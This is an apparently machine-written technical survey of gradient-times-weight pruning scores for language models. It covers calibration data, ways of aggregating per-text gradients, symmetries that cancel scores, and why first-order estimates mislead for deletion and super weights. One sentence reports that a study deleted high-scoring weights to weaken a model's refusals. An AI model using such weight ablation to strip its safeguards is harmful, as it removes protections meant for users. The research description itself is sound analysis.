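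The number of texts matters much less with Wanda than with SparseGPT. Going from one passage to 128 lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 12.50 to 11.56 with Wanda, and from 55.26 to 11.12 with SparseGPT. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) varied the number from 64 to 2,048 with Wanda and a related method. Average accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the gaps between text sources remained. More text reduces sampling noise, but it does not correct for a source that poorly represents what the model should keep.

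Ji, Xiang and colleagues compared four text sources on DCLM-7B, a model whose training data is public, and repeated each test with 20 random samples. With Wanda, the gap between the best and worst sources was less than 0.1 points when they removed less than half of the weights, 0.5 points at 50 percent and 2.3 points at 60 percent. The model's own training data gave the best results and Wikipedia the worst. The researchers concluded that similarity to the training data matters more than quality, although four sources are few for such a conclusion.

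Text that the model wrote itself did slightly better than its training data. Ji, Xiang and colleagues had the model continue the opening tokens of existing texts, then discarded the 20 percent of continuations with the highest perplexity. At 60 percent pruning with Wanda, replacing Wikipedia text with the remaining continuations raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 64.7 percent. The cancellation described above does not affect this result, because Wanda does not use the slope of the loss. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) also has the model generate its own calibration text.

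Other comparisons also find no single best source of calibration text. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) reports that C4 reliably gives usable models but that some kinds of task data do better. According to *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration For Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), calibrating in a given language preserves the model's ability to predict text in that language but does not necessarily help with tasks. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that sentiment classification is sensitive to the calibration texts, but that they have fairly little effect on judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

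Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show how much an average score can conceal. They removed 60 percent of the weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured how much of its original performance it kept in four areas. They compared 15 single sources of calibration text with a balanced mixture of general, commonsense, code and math text, using 128 passages each time and averaging the results over eight random seeds. The table gives the percentage of performance kept with C4, the math collection MetaMath and the mixture.

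| Method and texts | General | Commonsense | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| SparseGPT, MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| SparseGPT, mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Wanda, C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Wanda, MetaMath | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 | 34.9 |
| Wanda, mixture | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 37.8 |

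With SparseGPT, the choice of texts hardly affects commonsense scores, but code ability almost disappears when the texts come from C4. The differences are much smaller with Wanda. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive because it also uses the texts to adjust the remaining weights. Gradient-times-weight scoring leaves those weights unchanged, so the Wanda results are the closer comparison in this respect.

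### Alternatives to the loss on one correct token

The usual loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next token, and Zhu and colleagues object that this ignores the rest of the prediction. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2, and that deleting a neuron changes these to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The loss stays at 0.69, although the prediction has changed considerably. A large calibration set partly answers this objection, because one of the alternatives will be the correct token in other texts.

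If the loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, every first-order score is zero before any weight is deleted. The model still makes the same predictions as the original, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero for every weight. Zhu and colleagues point out that SDMPrune, an earlier method of this kind, has to start with the ordinary loss for this reason.

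The curvature of the divergence does not vanish, so deleting a small weight causes a divergence of about ½ w_i² times the average squared gradient of single predictions, with the next token sampled from the model. A squared-gradient score computed on such samples therefore takes the whole prediction into account.

Zhu and colleagues chose to differentiate the entropy of the prediction instead:

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

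The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one token dominates. In the example above, entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits, which reflects a change that the loss does not. Entropy can also be calculated without a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues multiply the slope of the entropy by each neuron's activation, average the absolute values over the texts, and delete the neurons with the lowest scores.

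Entropy also fails to reflect some changes, because it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. If a deletion changed the same prediction from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a wrong token would become the most likely. The loss would rise from 0.69 to 1.20, but the entropy would stay the same. The sign of an entropy score also shows only whether the model becomes more or less certain, so the score is unsuitable for finding weights that support a particular answer.

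Zhu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B without retraining and found a small advantage for the entropy criterion over the usual loss. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 53.1 percent with entropy and 52.6 percent with the loss after 20 percent pruning, and 47.3 and 46.8 percent after 30 percent pruning. They also measured how far the pruned models' predictions were from the original model's on 5,000 prompts. The distance was slightly smaller with entropy, at 0.241 compared with 0.243 after 20 percent pruning and 0.353 compared with 0.362 after 30 percent. The half-point difference in accuracy is smaller than the differences Williams and Aletras found from changing only the calibration texts, so these results do not establish that entropy is better.

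Ai and colleagues also replace the loss with the highest logit at each position, averaged over all positions. Logits are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. With 20 percent of Llama3.1-8B removed, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 55.1 percent, compared with 51.3 when they used the loss. Nearly all of the gain came from a coding test (23.8 against 10.8) and a math test (49.0 against 43.3), and the loss did better on easy science questions. Adding the same number to every logit changes this average but not the probabilities, so the score can assign importance to weights that have no effect on the predictions.

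### Scoring without real data

In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) score weights without any existing texts. They have the model write prompts from random tokens in its vocabulary, and use these prompts as the calibration data. They use the scores to choose which weights to freeze when they fine-tune models that handle images and text, so that the models keep their earlier abilities.

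For a weight W_ab that multiplies the activation x_b and adds the result to y_a, the score is

‖J_a‖ · |W_ab| · |x_b|

averaged over the generated prompts. J_a lists the slopes of all the model's outputs with respect to y_a, and ‖J_a‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Gradient times weight has the same structure, but with the slope of the loss in place of ‖J_a‖.

Computing J_a directly would take one backward pass per output. Hwang and colleagues instead give each output a random plus or minus sign, add up the signed outputs, and take the slope of the total. The square of that slope equals ‖J_a‖² on average. For example, if two outputs have slopes 3 and 4, the total has slope 7, 1, −1 or −7, and the squares average 25, which is 3² + 4². A few random draws per prompt are therefore enough for an estimate.

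Because this score does not use the loss, slopes do not cancel on the model's own text as they do with signed scores. But it can never be negative, so it cannot show whether a weight helps or hinders a prediction. It also measures changes in the model's outputs, which may be large even when the loss barely changes. Finally, it does not target a particular behavior. A model that starts from random tokens may seldom write in a rare language or produce requests it would refuse, so weights that matter only in those cases would receive low scores.

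## Turning per-text gradients into one score

A calibration set of 128 texts gives 128 gradients for every weight, and so 128 products of weight and gradient. To rank the weights, researchers combine these products into one number per weight. They may average the signed products (the signed mean), take the absolute value of that average, average the absolute values, or average the squares. The choice can change the ranking, as in this example with three weights and two texts.

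| Weight | Text 1 | Text 2 | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

By the absolute value of the mean, A is the least important of the three weights. By the mean of absolute values, B is.

### Which question each average answers

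Only the signed mean estimates the change in average loss. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the per-text gradients, so the signed mean equals the weight times the gradient of the average loss. Flipping its sign gives the first-order estimate of how deleting the weight changes the average loss over the calibration set. By this estimate, deleting B or C raises the average loss by 0.2, and deleting A leaves it unchanged. The absolute value of the mean gives the size of the estimated change but not its direction.

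The mean of absolute values estimates how much the loss changes on a typical text, in either direction. For A it is 0.3, the predicted size of the change on each text. This score suits someone who wants to preserve the model's behavior on every text, because they would need to keep a weight that helps with medical text and hurts legal text equally.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored attention heads this way, taking the absolute value for each text before averaging. They called the absolute value "crucial" because without it, strongly positive and strongly negative contributions from different texts would cancel out. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) gives the same reason and adds that the summed scores of the removed heads are an upper limit on the size of the first-order change in average loss, because the absolute value of an average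 is never larger than the average of the absolute values.

That limit can be far above the actual change when the products are noisy. Suppose a weight's products follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean of their absolute values is about 0.008, eight times the size of the true mean, and adding texts does not lower it. A weight with the same spread and a true mean of zero gets almost the same score.

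The signed mean approaches −0.001 slowly as texts are added. With 400 texts, about as many as Orgad and colleagues used, its standard error is 0.01/√400 = 0.0005, so even the sign is not quite certain. Noise also inflates the absolute value of the mean, but by less as texts are added. A weight with a true mean of zero would score about 0.0004 on 400 texts and 0.00008 on 10,000.

To measure this noise while computing the scores, the program only has to keep a running total of the squared gradients alongside the usual total. The variance across texts is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Dividing the variance by the number of texts and then taking the square root gives the standard error.

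A list of extreme scores needs a stricter test than a single weight's score does. If every true mean were zero in a model with 8 billion weights, normally distributed noise would put about 80,000 weights more than 4.3 standard errors below zero. The longest lists that Orgad and colleagues would delete from a model of this size contain as many weights. They tested the models after deleting the listed weights, which is better evidence than the scores alone.

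### Two published formulas

Wei and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues both adapt the SNIP score to find weights behind a behavior. For a weight w, a text x and calibration data D, their formulas are:

Wei and colleagues: I(w) = average over x in D of |w · ∂L(x)/∂w|

Orgad and colleagues, for the target behavior: I(w) = average over x in D of w · ∂L(x)/∂w

The absolute value inside the average also affects how the score must be computed. Orgad and colleagues can average the loss over the whole dataset and take the gradient of that average, which gives the same result as averaging the scores of single texts. But the formula of Wei and colleagues requires a separate gradient for each text. When several texts go through the model as one batch, the usual backward pass returns only their combined gradient, in which 0.3 and −0.3 have already canceled.

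The program therefore needs a separate gradient for each text. Because the weight does not change between texts, the program can add up the absolute gradients and multiply by the weight's absolute value at the end. *TriSP* (2026), a pruning method for language models, accumulates absolute gradients text by text. The extra running total takes as much memory as the gradients.

Some implementations fall between the two formulas. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) computed SNIP scores on batches of 256, 64 or 16 images, depending on the dataset, and summed the scores over the batches. Products with opposite signs cancel within a batch but not between batches. For a weight whose products are mostly noise, batches of 16 give scores about four times as large as batches of 256, while the score of a weight with a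 consistent slope hardly changes. Text length has a similar effect, because implementations usually average the loss over a text's tokens before taking the gradient. Absolute scores are therefore hard to reproduce unless researchers state the batch size and text length.

Papers use the name SNIP for scores that average and take absolute values in different orders. In the original paper, Lee and colleagues take the gradient of the average loss and then its absolute value, whereas Wei and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. Orgad and colleagues use "the SNIP score with absolute values" to find weights that matter for general ability, and that phrase could mean either order.

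### When to keep the sign

Orgad and colleagues keep the sign only for the target behavior, because they consider signed scores more sensitive to noise and harder to interpret on general text. In their tests, this combination of signed and absolute scores gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and keeping other abilities. To weaken refusals, they instead deleted the weights with the most positive scores.

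In ordinary compression, a large predicted drop in loss from deleting a weight is better treated as a sign that the model is sensitive to that weight than as a reason to delete it. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues pruned an image network by the signed curvature score of *Optimal Brain Damage* and got poor results, even though the squares of the same scores agreed well with measured importance. They explain that some curvatures in a deep network are negative, and that removing the filters with negative scores made the network less stable. Datta and colleagues likewise saw language models collapse after masking either end of the signed ranking.

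Datta and colleagues also used the scores to decide which layers should receive more expert modules, which are parallel blocks added to a layer. In LLaMA3.2-3B, allocating by the weights whose deletion should lower the loss the most gave the best average accuracy, 61.9 percent. In Gemma3-12B, allocating by absolute scores did best, at 84.4 percent. Both beat the best allocation made without the scores by about one point, which is little evidence for either choice.

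### Squares and Fisher information

The mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For C in the table, that is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. A's 0.09 is all variance, and B's 0.04 comes entirely from the mean. A high score can therefore come from a consistent slope or from one that varies between texts.

Half the mean of squares also estimates the curvature term when Fisher information replaces the Hessian, as it does in several pruning methods listed in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026). If each column of the table were a single prediction instead of a text, deleting A would raise the average loss by about 0.045, although the linear term predicts no change.

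Molchanov and colleagues make the same connection for gates on neurons, but in practice they average the gradient over a batch before squaring it. On the ImageNet photo dataset, they used batches of 256 images. If the images are independent, the result is the square of the mean gradient plus only 1/256 of the variance. When the mean is exactly zero for every weight, averaging first scales all scores equally, so the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, it favors weights whose gradients are consistent across images. They also tried a separate gradient for each image and saw no improvement, but they changed how they combined weights into groups at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

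### Scores for neurons, heads and matrices

To remove a neuron, an attention head or a matrix, engineers delete a whole group of weights. The first-order estimate for this is minus the sum of the group's signed scores. Molchanov and colleagues compare two ways of turning these scores into a positive number:

square of the sum: (Σ w_s g_s)²

sum of squares: Σ (w_s g_s)²

For example, a neuron with four weights might have signed scores of 0.03, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.01. They add up to zero, so the square of the sum is zero, while the sum of squares is 0.0018. If all four scores were 0.02, the square of the sum would be 0.0064 and the sum of squares 0.0016.

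The square of the sum is the square of the change in loss predicted by the Taylor expansion. The sum of squares leaves out the products of different weights' scores, as if each weight were deleted separately. Molchanov and colleagues nevertheless prefer the sum of squares when they score weights directly, because the square of the sum had a very low correlation with measured importance in large groups. They attribute this to gradients averaging out to nearly zero by the end of training.

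Curvature probably makes the problem worse in large groups. The curvature part of the estimate has a term for every pair of weights, so a group of 1,000 weights has a million terms. If the signed scores largely cancel, the linear estimate can be a tiny part of the true effect. The sum of squares can't cancel, so it still reflects how sensitive the loss is to the individual weights, but it no longer predicts the size of the change. It also grows with the number of weights, which favors large groups. Dividing by the number of weights corrects for this, but the score then measures importance per weight instead of the importance of the group.

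With several texts, the result also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after adding the group's scores. Suppose a head has two weights, with signed scores of 0.3 and −0.1 on one text and −0.3 and 0.1 on another. The head's total is 0.2 on the first text and −0.2 on the second. Averaging the totals gives zero. Averaging their absolute values, as Michel and colleagues do, gives 0.2. Taking the absolute value of each weight's score before adding gives 0.4.

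### Groups whose scores cancel exactly

Some groups have a total of exactly zero because of the model's architecture, whatever the training or the texts. This happens when multiplying all the weights in a group by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, call this a scale symmetry. If α is the multiplier, then

L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0

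The right-hand side does not depend on α, so the slope of the left-hand side with respect to α is zero. By the chain rule, that slope at α = 1 is Σ w_s g_s, so the group's signed scores add up to zero.

Normalization layers create this symmetry because they divide a list of numbers by its overall size. Take two weights, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.8, and a loss of 1 − w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²). The loss is 0.4 and the gradients are −0.64 and 0.48, so the signed scores are −0.384 and 0.384. These sum to zero, so the first-order estimate is that deleting both weights leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, normalization layers add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the fraction is zero when both weights are zero, and deleting them raises the loss by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.

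Adding the curvature term does not help, because it is also zero for deleting the whole group. Kunin and colleagues show that under this symmetry, the Hessian multiplied by the group's weights equals minus the group's gradient, and multiplying by the weights again gives zero. All higher-order terms are zero too, because the loss stays constant as the weights shrink and changes only when they are at, or extremely close to, zero.

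The query weights of some language models, such as Qwen3, are an example. An attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to determine which tokens it draws on. These models normalize each head's query vector before the comparison, so the signed scores of the head's query weights add up to zero on every text, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. Deleting these weights makes every comparison equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens. This could do great harm if the head's function was to pick out one particular token. Averaging absolute values over texts does not help if the scores are first summed within the head, because each text's total is already zero.

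In most current language models, the signed scores of a much larger group of weights also cancel. Every layer adds its output to a running vector, which later layers normalize before using, so multiplying the input embeddings and all the matrices that write to this vector by the same number doesn't change the model's output. This holds if the model has no bias terms and doesn't reuse its embeddings at the output. The signed scores of these weights therefore add up to zero, even though deleting them all would leave the model with no information about the text.

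Molchanov and colleagues saw the effect in an image network. When they moved the gates in part of each block from just after a normalization layer to just before it, the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance fell from 0.955 to 0.275. They recommend placing the gate after the normalization. For a query, this means multiplying the normalized vector by a gate and taking the slope with respect to the gate. Summing squares or absolute values over single weights also avoids the cancellation. A model has far fewer heads than weights, so ablating every head directly is often feasible.

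In a related symmetry, multiplying one group of weights by α and dividing another by α leaves the loss unchanged. Kunin and colleagues show that the two groups then have the same total signed score. In a transformer, this applies to the value and output matrices of an attention layer without biases. Together, these matrices determine what information the heads copy. In image networks, it applies to the incoming and outgoing weights of many neurons. Zeroing either set switches such a neuron off, and both sets give the same first-order estimate of the effect, so adding their signed scores would count the neuron twice.

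These equalities are also a quick test of scoring code. If the totals differ by more than rounding error, either the code has a bug or the architecture lacks the assumed symmetry.

### Ranking across the whole model or within a row

Once every weight has a score, researchers can rank all the weights in the model together or separately within each layer, matrix or row of a matrix. Lee and colleagues keep the highest-scoring weights in the whole network. Wei and colleagues compare each weight only with others in its row, which all feed the same output.

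First-order estimates all predict a change in the same loss, so in principle they can be compared across the whole model, but the size of a layer affects its scores. Tanaka and colleagues prove that in a simple feedforward network, every layer has the same total signed score, if biases are ignored. The proof uses the fact that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal total signed scores, and applies it layer by layer. The average score in a layer is therefore inversely proportional to its number of weights. If the total is 2, the average is 0.002 in a layer with 1,000 weights and 0.00002 in one with 100,000.

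Ranking all weights together then removes weights mainly from the largest layer. At high pruning rates, it can empty that layer while other layers still have weights left, which disconnects the network's input from its output. Tanaka and colleagues observed this in image networks pruned before training, including with SNIP, although the proof does not strictly apply to SNIP's absolute scores. Recomputing the scores between rounds of pruning helps because a layer's average score rises as the layer shrinks, but with SNIP this only delayed the collapse. Their own score, SynFlow, avoids the collapse with 100 rounds of pruning and a loss that makes every score positive.

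Language models are less prone to this problem because information can bypass any layer through the running vector, and engineers rarely prune them so heavily. In the image tests, SynFlow consistently beat SNIP only after about 97 percent of the weights had been removed. But layer size still affects the scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output matrix of an attention layer has four times as many weights as the value matrix. Their total signed scores are equal, so the average signed score in the output matrix is exactly a quarter of that in the value matrix. Absolute scores do not have to follow this ratio, but they probably show a similar tendency.

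Michel and colleagues normalize the scores within each layer by dividing each head's score by the overall size of the scores in its layer, and then rank all the heads together. They took this normalization from a 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues criticized their earlier method because it assumes that all layers are equally important and fails in networks with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. Transformers also have skip connections, so normalizing by layer may hide real differences between layers.

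Ranking within rows discards most of what the gradient adds. On a single token, the absolute score of a weight is |w_ab| · |x_b| times the absolute slope of the loss with respect to output a, where x_b is the weight's incoming activation. That slope is the same for every weight in the row, so the order within the row depends only on |w_ab| · |x_b|, much as in Wanda. Over many tokens, the slopes affect the order only by giving more influence to tokens on which the output strongly affects the loss. The ranking no longer reflects whether one output is more important than another.

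For example, suppose the scores in one row are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and those in another are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping the top half overall preserves the first row and deletes the second. Keeping the top half of each row preserves 9, 8, 4 and 3. The row-by-row choice avoids cutting off an output completely, but it deletes a weight with a score of 7 and keeps one with a score of 3.

Row-wise ranking is also too coarse for selecting very few weights. Taking even one weight from each row of 4,096 selects 0.024 percent of them, whereas Orgad and colleagues delete at most about 0.001 percent of the model. To select so few, researchers have to rank weights in groups larger than a row, and the selected weights may then be concentrated in a few places. When Datta and colleagues selected the two most extreme weights per million in Gemma3-12B, most came from the last layers, with up to 6,665 from a single layer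 of 224 million weights. Yet the average score was typically higher in the early and middle layers. Which layers seem to matter most can therefore depend on whether researchers count extreme weights or average the scores of all weights.

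## Why the estimate can be wrong for a single weight

Gradient-times-weight scoring measures how the loss responds when a weight shrinks slightly, whereas ablation removes the weight entirely. Datta and colleagues prove a formula for small proportional changes. If every weight w_i becomes w_i(1 + ε_i), the loss changes by about

Σ ε_i w_i g_i

with an error that shrinks with the square of the changes. The theorem holds only for sufficiently small ε, so it does not cover deletion, where ε = −1.

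The product w_i g_i is the exact slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of |w_i|. On that logarithmic scale, deleting the weight is an infinitely large step, because each halving lowers the logarithm by 0.69 and no number of halvings reaches zero. The first-order estimate instead extends the slope along the ordinary scale, where zero is only |w_i| away.

### The size of the error

The exact effect of deleting a weight w depends on the gradient at every value between w and zero. If g(v) is the gradient when the weight has the value v and all other weights stay fixed, then

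L(0) − L(w) = −∫₀^w g(v) dv = −w × (average gradient along the path)

The first-order estimate replaces this average with the gradient at the starting point. It is exact if the gradient stays constant along the way.

If the gradient instead changes at a constant rate h, it goes from g at the start to g − hw at zero, and its average is g − ½hw. The true effect then exceeds the estimate by ½hw². Dividing the size of this error by the size of the estimate, |wg|, gives the relative error:

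|h||w| / (2|g|)

The product hw is the change in the gradient as the weight goes to zero, so the relative error is half that change divided by the starting gradient. The earlier toy weight of 0.02 has a gradient of 0.52 and a curvature of 1, so the relative error is 0.02 / 1.04, or about 2 percent.

When the curvature is positive, the true change in loss is higher than the estimate. The estimate therefore understates the harm from deleting a useful weight and overstates the benefit from deleting one that seems harmful. In the second case, if the error is larger than the size of the estimate, deleting the weight raises the loss even though the estimate predicts a fall.

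In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the same ratio as a reliability score for attribution patching, a related method. Attribution patching gives a first-order estimate of the effect of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with its value on a matched prompt and measure how the output changes. Higher-order terms add a further error, which Zhang and Wang show grows no faster than the cube of the change in the activation if the curvature varies smoothly.

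### A case where sign and size are both wrong

Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1.9)² and the weight is 2. The gradient is 0.1, so the estimated change in loss from deleting the weight is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. But deletion raises the loss from ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 to ½ × 1.9² = 1.805. The true change is +1.8, which is nine times the size of the estimate and opposite in sign.

The estimate is accurate for small changes. Shrinking the weight by 1 percent, from 2 to 1.98, lowers the loss by 0.0018, close to the predicted 0.002. As the weight shrinks further, the loss reaches its minimum at 1.9, returns to its starting value at 1.8 and then keeps rising. The gradient goes from 0.1 to −1.9 as the weight goes from 2 to 0, and averages −0.9, so deleting the weight changes the loss by −2 × (−0.9) = 1.8. The formula for the relative error gives 1 × 2 / (2 × 0.1) = 10, so it would have shown that the error is 10 times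 the size of the estimate.

For a loss of this shape, the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the best value of the weight lies between half its current value and its current value. If the best value were 2.1 instead of 1.9, the estimate would have the right sign but would be one eleventh of the true effect (+0.2 against +2.2).

### Small gradients at well-fitted weights

Training moves weights toward values where the average gradient is small, which also makes the denominator of the relative error small. The average gradient can be small even if the weight matters a lot on individual tokens. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on single tokens while training models with 14 million to 472 million weights. Early in training, progress slowed abruptly because improvements on some tokens increasingly made predictions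 on others worse. During this slowdown, the share of per-token loss changes that canceled out rose from about 50 to 95 percent, and the per-token gradients also opposed one another.

Curvature does not cancel the way gradients do, because by the Fisher argument it is roughly an average of squared gradients. In the earlier example of a weight of 0.1, whose gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 canceled, the curvature term was 0.00045. If the gradients were 0.301 and −0.299 instead, the estimate would be a 0.0001 drop in loss, but deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.00035.

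### Saturated attention

Softmax, the function that attention heads use to turn scores into shares of attention, is nearly flat when one token has almost all of the attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 8. The first token gets 99.97 percent of the attention, and the slope of its share with respect to the score difference is only 0.000335. If deleting a query weight removed the whole difference, each token would get 50 percent. The first-order estimate of the drop in the first token's share is 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027, but the actual drop is 0.4997, 186 times as large.

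More generally, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a token with a small share α gains a large share only when its score changes by about log(1/α). In the example, the second token's share is 0.000335, so its score would have to change by about 8. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the gradient in a saturated region as "locally uninformative".

The softmax at the model's output can saturate too. If the correct token leads the only alternative by 8 logits and deleting a weight removes that lead, the loss rises from 0.0003 to 0.69, but the first-order estimate is a rise of 0.0027.

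Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. They ranked its components by attribution patching and by actual patching, then compared the two rankings. Many queries and keys ranked much lower by the estimate than by their true effect, often where patching changed the attention a lot. They fixed most of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

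Saturation is probably a smaller problem for single weights. A head with 4,096 inputs and a query vector of 128 numbers has 524,288 query weights, so deleting one of them usually changes the attention scores very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* also reports that replacing the model's whole internal state at a position kept 90 percent of its effect when the attention shares were held fixed, so most of the effect in those experiments didn't depend on changes in those shares. The exact softmax fix is also less practical for single weights, because each weight would need its own recomputed attention pattern.

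### Effects that cancel along different paths

A weight can affect the output directly, through the running vector that every layer adds to, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. These effects can have opposite signs. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0100 along the direct path and lowers it by 0.0090 along the indirect path, for a total of 0.0010. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 0.0100 − 0.0099 = 0.0001, which is a tenth of the true total.

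Kramár and colleagues give this explanation for some components that attribution patching missed. They examined three of the neurons with the largest errors. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, compared with a median of 0.77 for components that had a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

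To find such components, they repeated the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking one of the opposing paths keeps it from cancelling the other. They averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The same procedure would work for weights, but it would take 32 extra backward passes in a 32-layer model, and the averaged score would no longer show whether deleting a weight raises or lowers the loss.

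Unreliable estimates are hard to recognize from the nearest part of the network alone. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature, that of the activation function, gave errors above 750 percent, worse than leaving them uncorrected. A matrix's output is linear in each of its weights, so a single weight has no local curvature, and all of the curvature comes from later computations.

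### Large contributions and super weights

The relative error also grows with the size of the weight and of its incoming activation. The gradient is proportional to that activation, x_b, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* shows that the curvature is proportional to x_b². If s and c are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds, the relative error on a single token is

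|w x_b| · |c| / (2|s|)

The product w x_b is the weight's contribution to the output. Since s and c are the same for every weight in a row, the relative error and the importance score, |w x_b s|, are both proportional to this contribution. Within a row, the estimate is therefore least reliable for the weights with the highest scores. Most weights contribute only a tiny part of an output, so their relative error is small unless the slope is very close to zero.

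The extreme case is the super weight, a single weight whose removal increases perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced the term in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and found these weights by looking for unusually large activations during one forward pass. The 2026 replication zeroed the weights the paper lists for five models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

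| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Only Mistral-7B collapsed after losing a single weight. In the other models, interactions between the deleted weights may have caused part of the damage. In the replication, the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B also produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages tested, so these positions are a stable property of the model, at least on Wikipedia text.

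There appear to be no published gradient-times-weight scores for known super weights, so it is unclear whether the score would identify them. It would probably not predict the size of the damage. The rise in OLMo-1B's perplexity corresponds to a rise of 8.2 in its average loss, and the model's largest weights have a size of about 0.83. For two weights to have a combined estimate of 8.2, at least one would need a gradient of about 5 or more. A gradient that large for one weight would be surprising in a trained model, because developers commonly scale down a training gradient when its overall size, across all weights, exceeds 1. Super weights could still rank near the top with a much smaller gradient.

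Normalization could explain such a gap. Suppose a super weight produces an activation of 1,000 in the running vector, while the other entries have an overall size of 10. After the vector is normalized to a total size of 1, the other entries have a size of about 0.01. Shrinking the large activation by 1 percent raises their size to only 0.0101, and extending that rate of change to full removal gives a first-order prediction of 0.02. Their actual size after removal is 1, because they are all that remains in the vector. Later layers would then receive inputs 100 times as large as usual in those entries. This explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested against gradient scores.

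The replication measured slopes and curvatures for candidate super weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Because activations were 5 to 10 times the average in most layers, its theory predicted curvatures 25 to 100 times those of random weights in the same matrix. The measured ratio had an average of 2.48 and a median of 0.86. Changing a candidate by 0.0001 changed the loss by a median of 1.09 times as much as the same change to a random weight. The paper cites the few very large ratios, up to about 74, as support for its theory, but the medians suggest that a typical candidate was no different from a random weight. The candidates were probably chosen by size, a method that had failed to identify super weights in five other models, so these measurements provide little evidence about real super weights.

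### Why accuracy over short steps does not carry over

First-order predictions can be very accurate for the small changes in training. Mircea and colleagues measured the loss on single tokens at several points along the next training update. They compared the actual change with a straight-line prediction from a very short step in the same direction. After the early slowdown, the correlation between actual and predicted changes was close to 1.

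Zeroing a weight moves it much further than one update does. With the Adam optimizer and a typical learning rate of 0.0003, an update changes each weight by roughly 0.0003. A weight of 0.02 would need about 67 updates in a row toward zero to reach it, and a weight of 0.83 would need about 2,800.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the direction of a change as well as its distance. A training update changes every weight at once and can be a longer step in total than a single deletion, but it roughly follows the gradient, so its first-order effect is large compared with the curvature term. Deletion moves a weight to zero whatever its gradient is, so its first-order effect may be tiny. Even when estimated and actual changes correlate highly across tokens, the estimated average change can be inaccurate, because most of the per-token changes cancel in the average.

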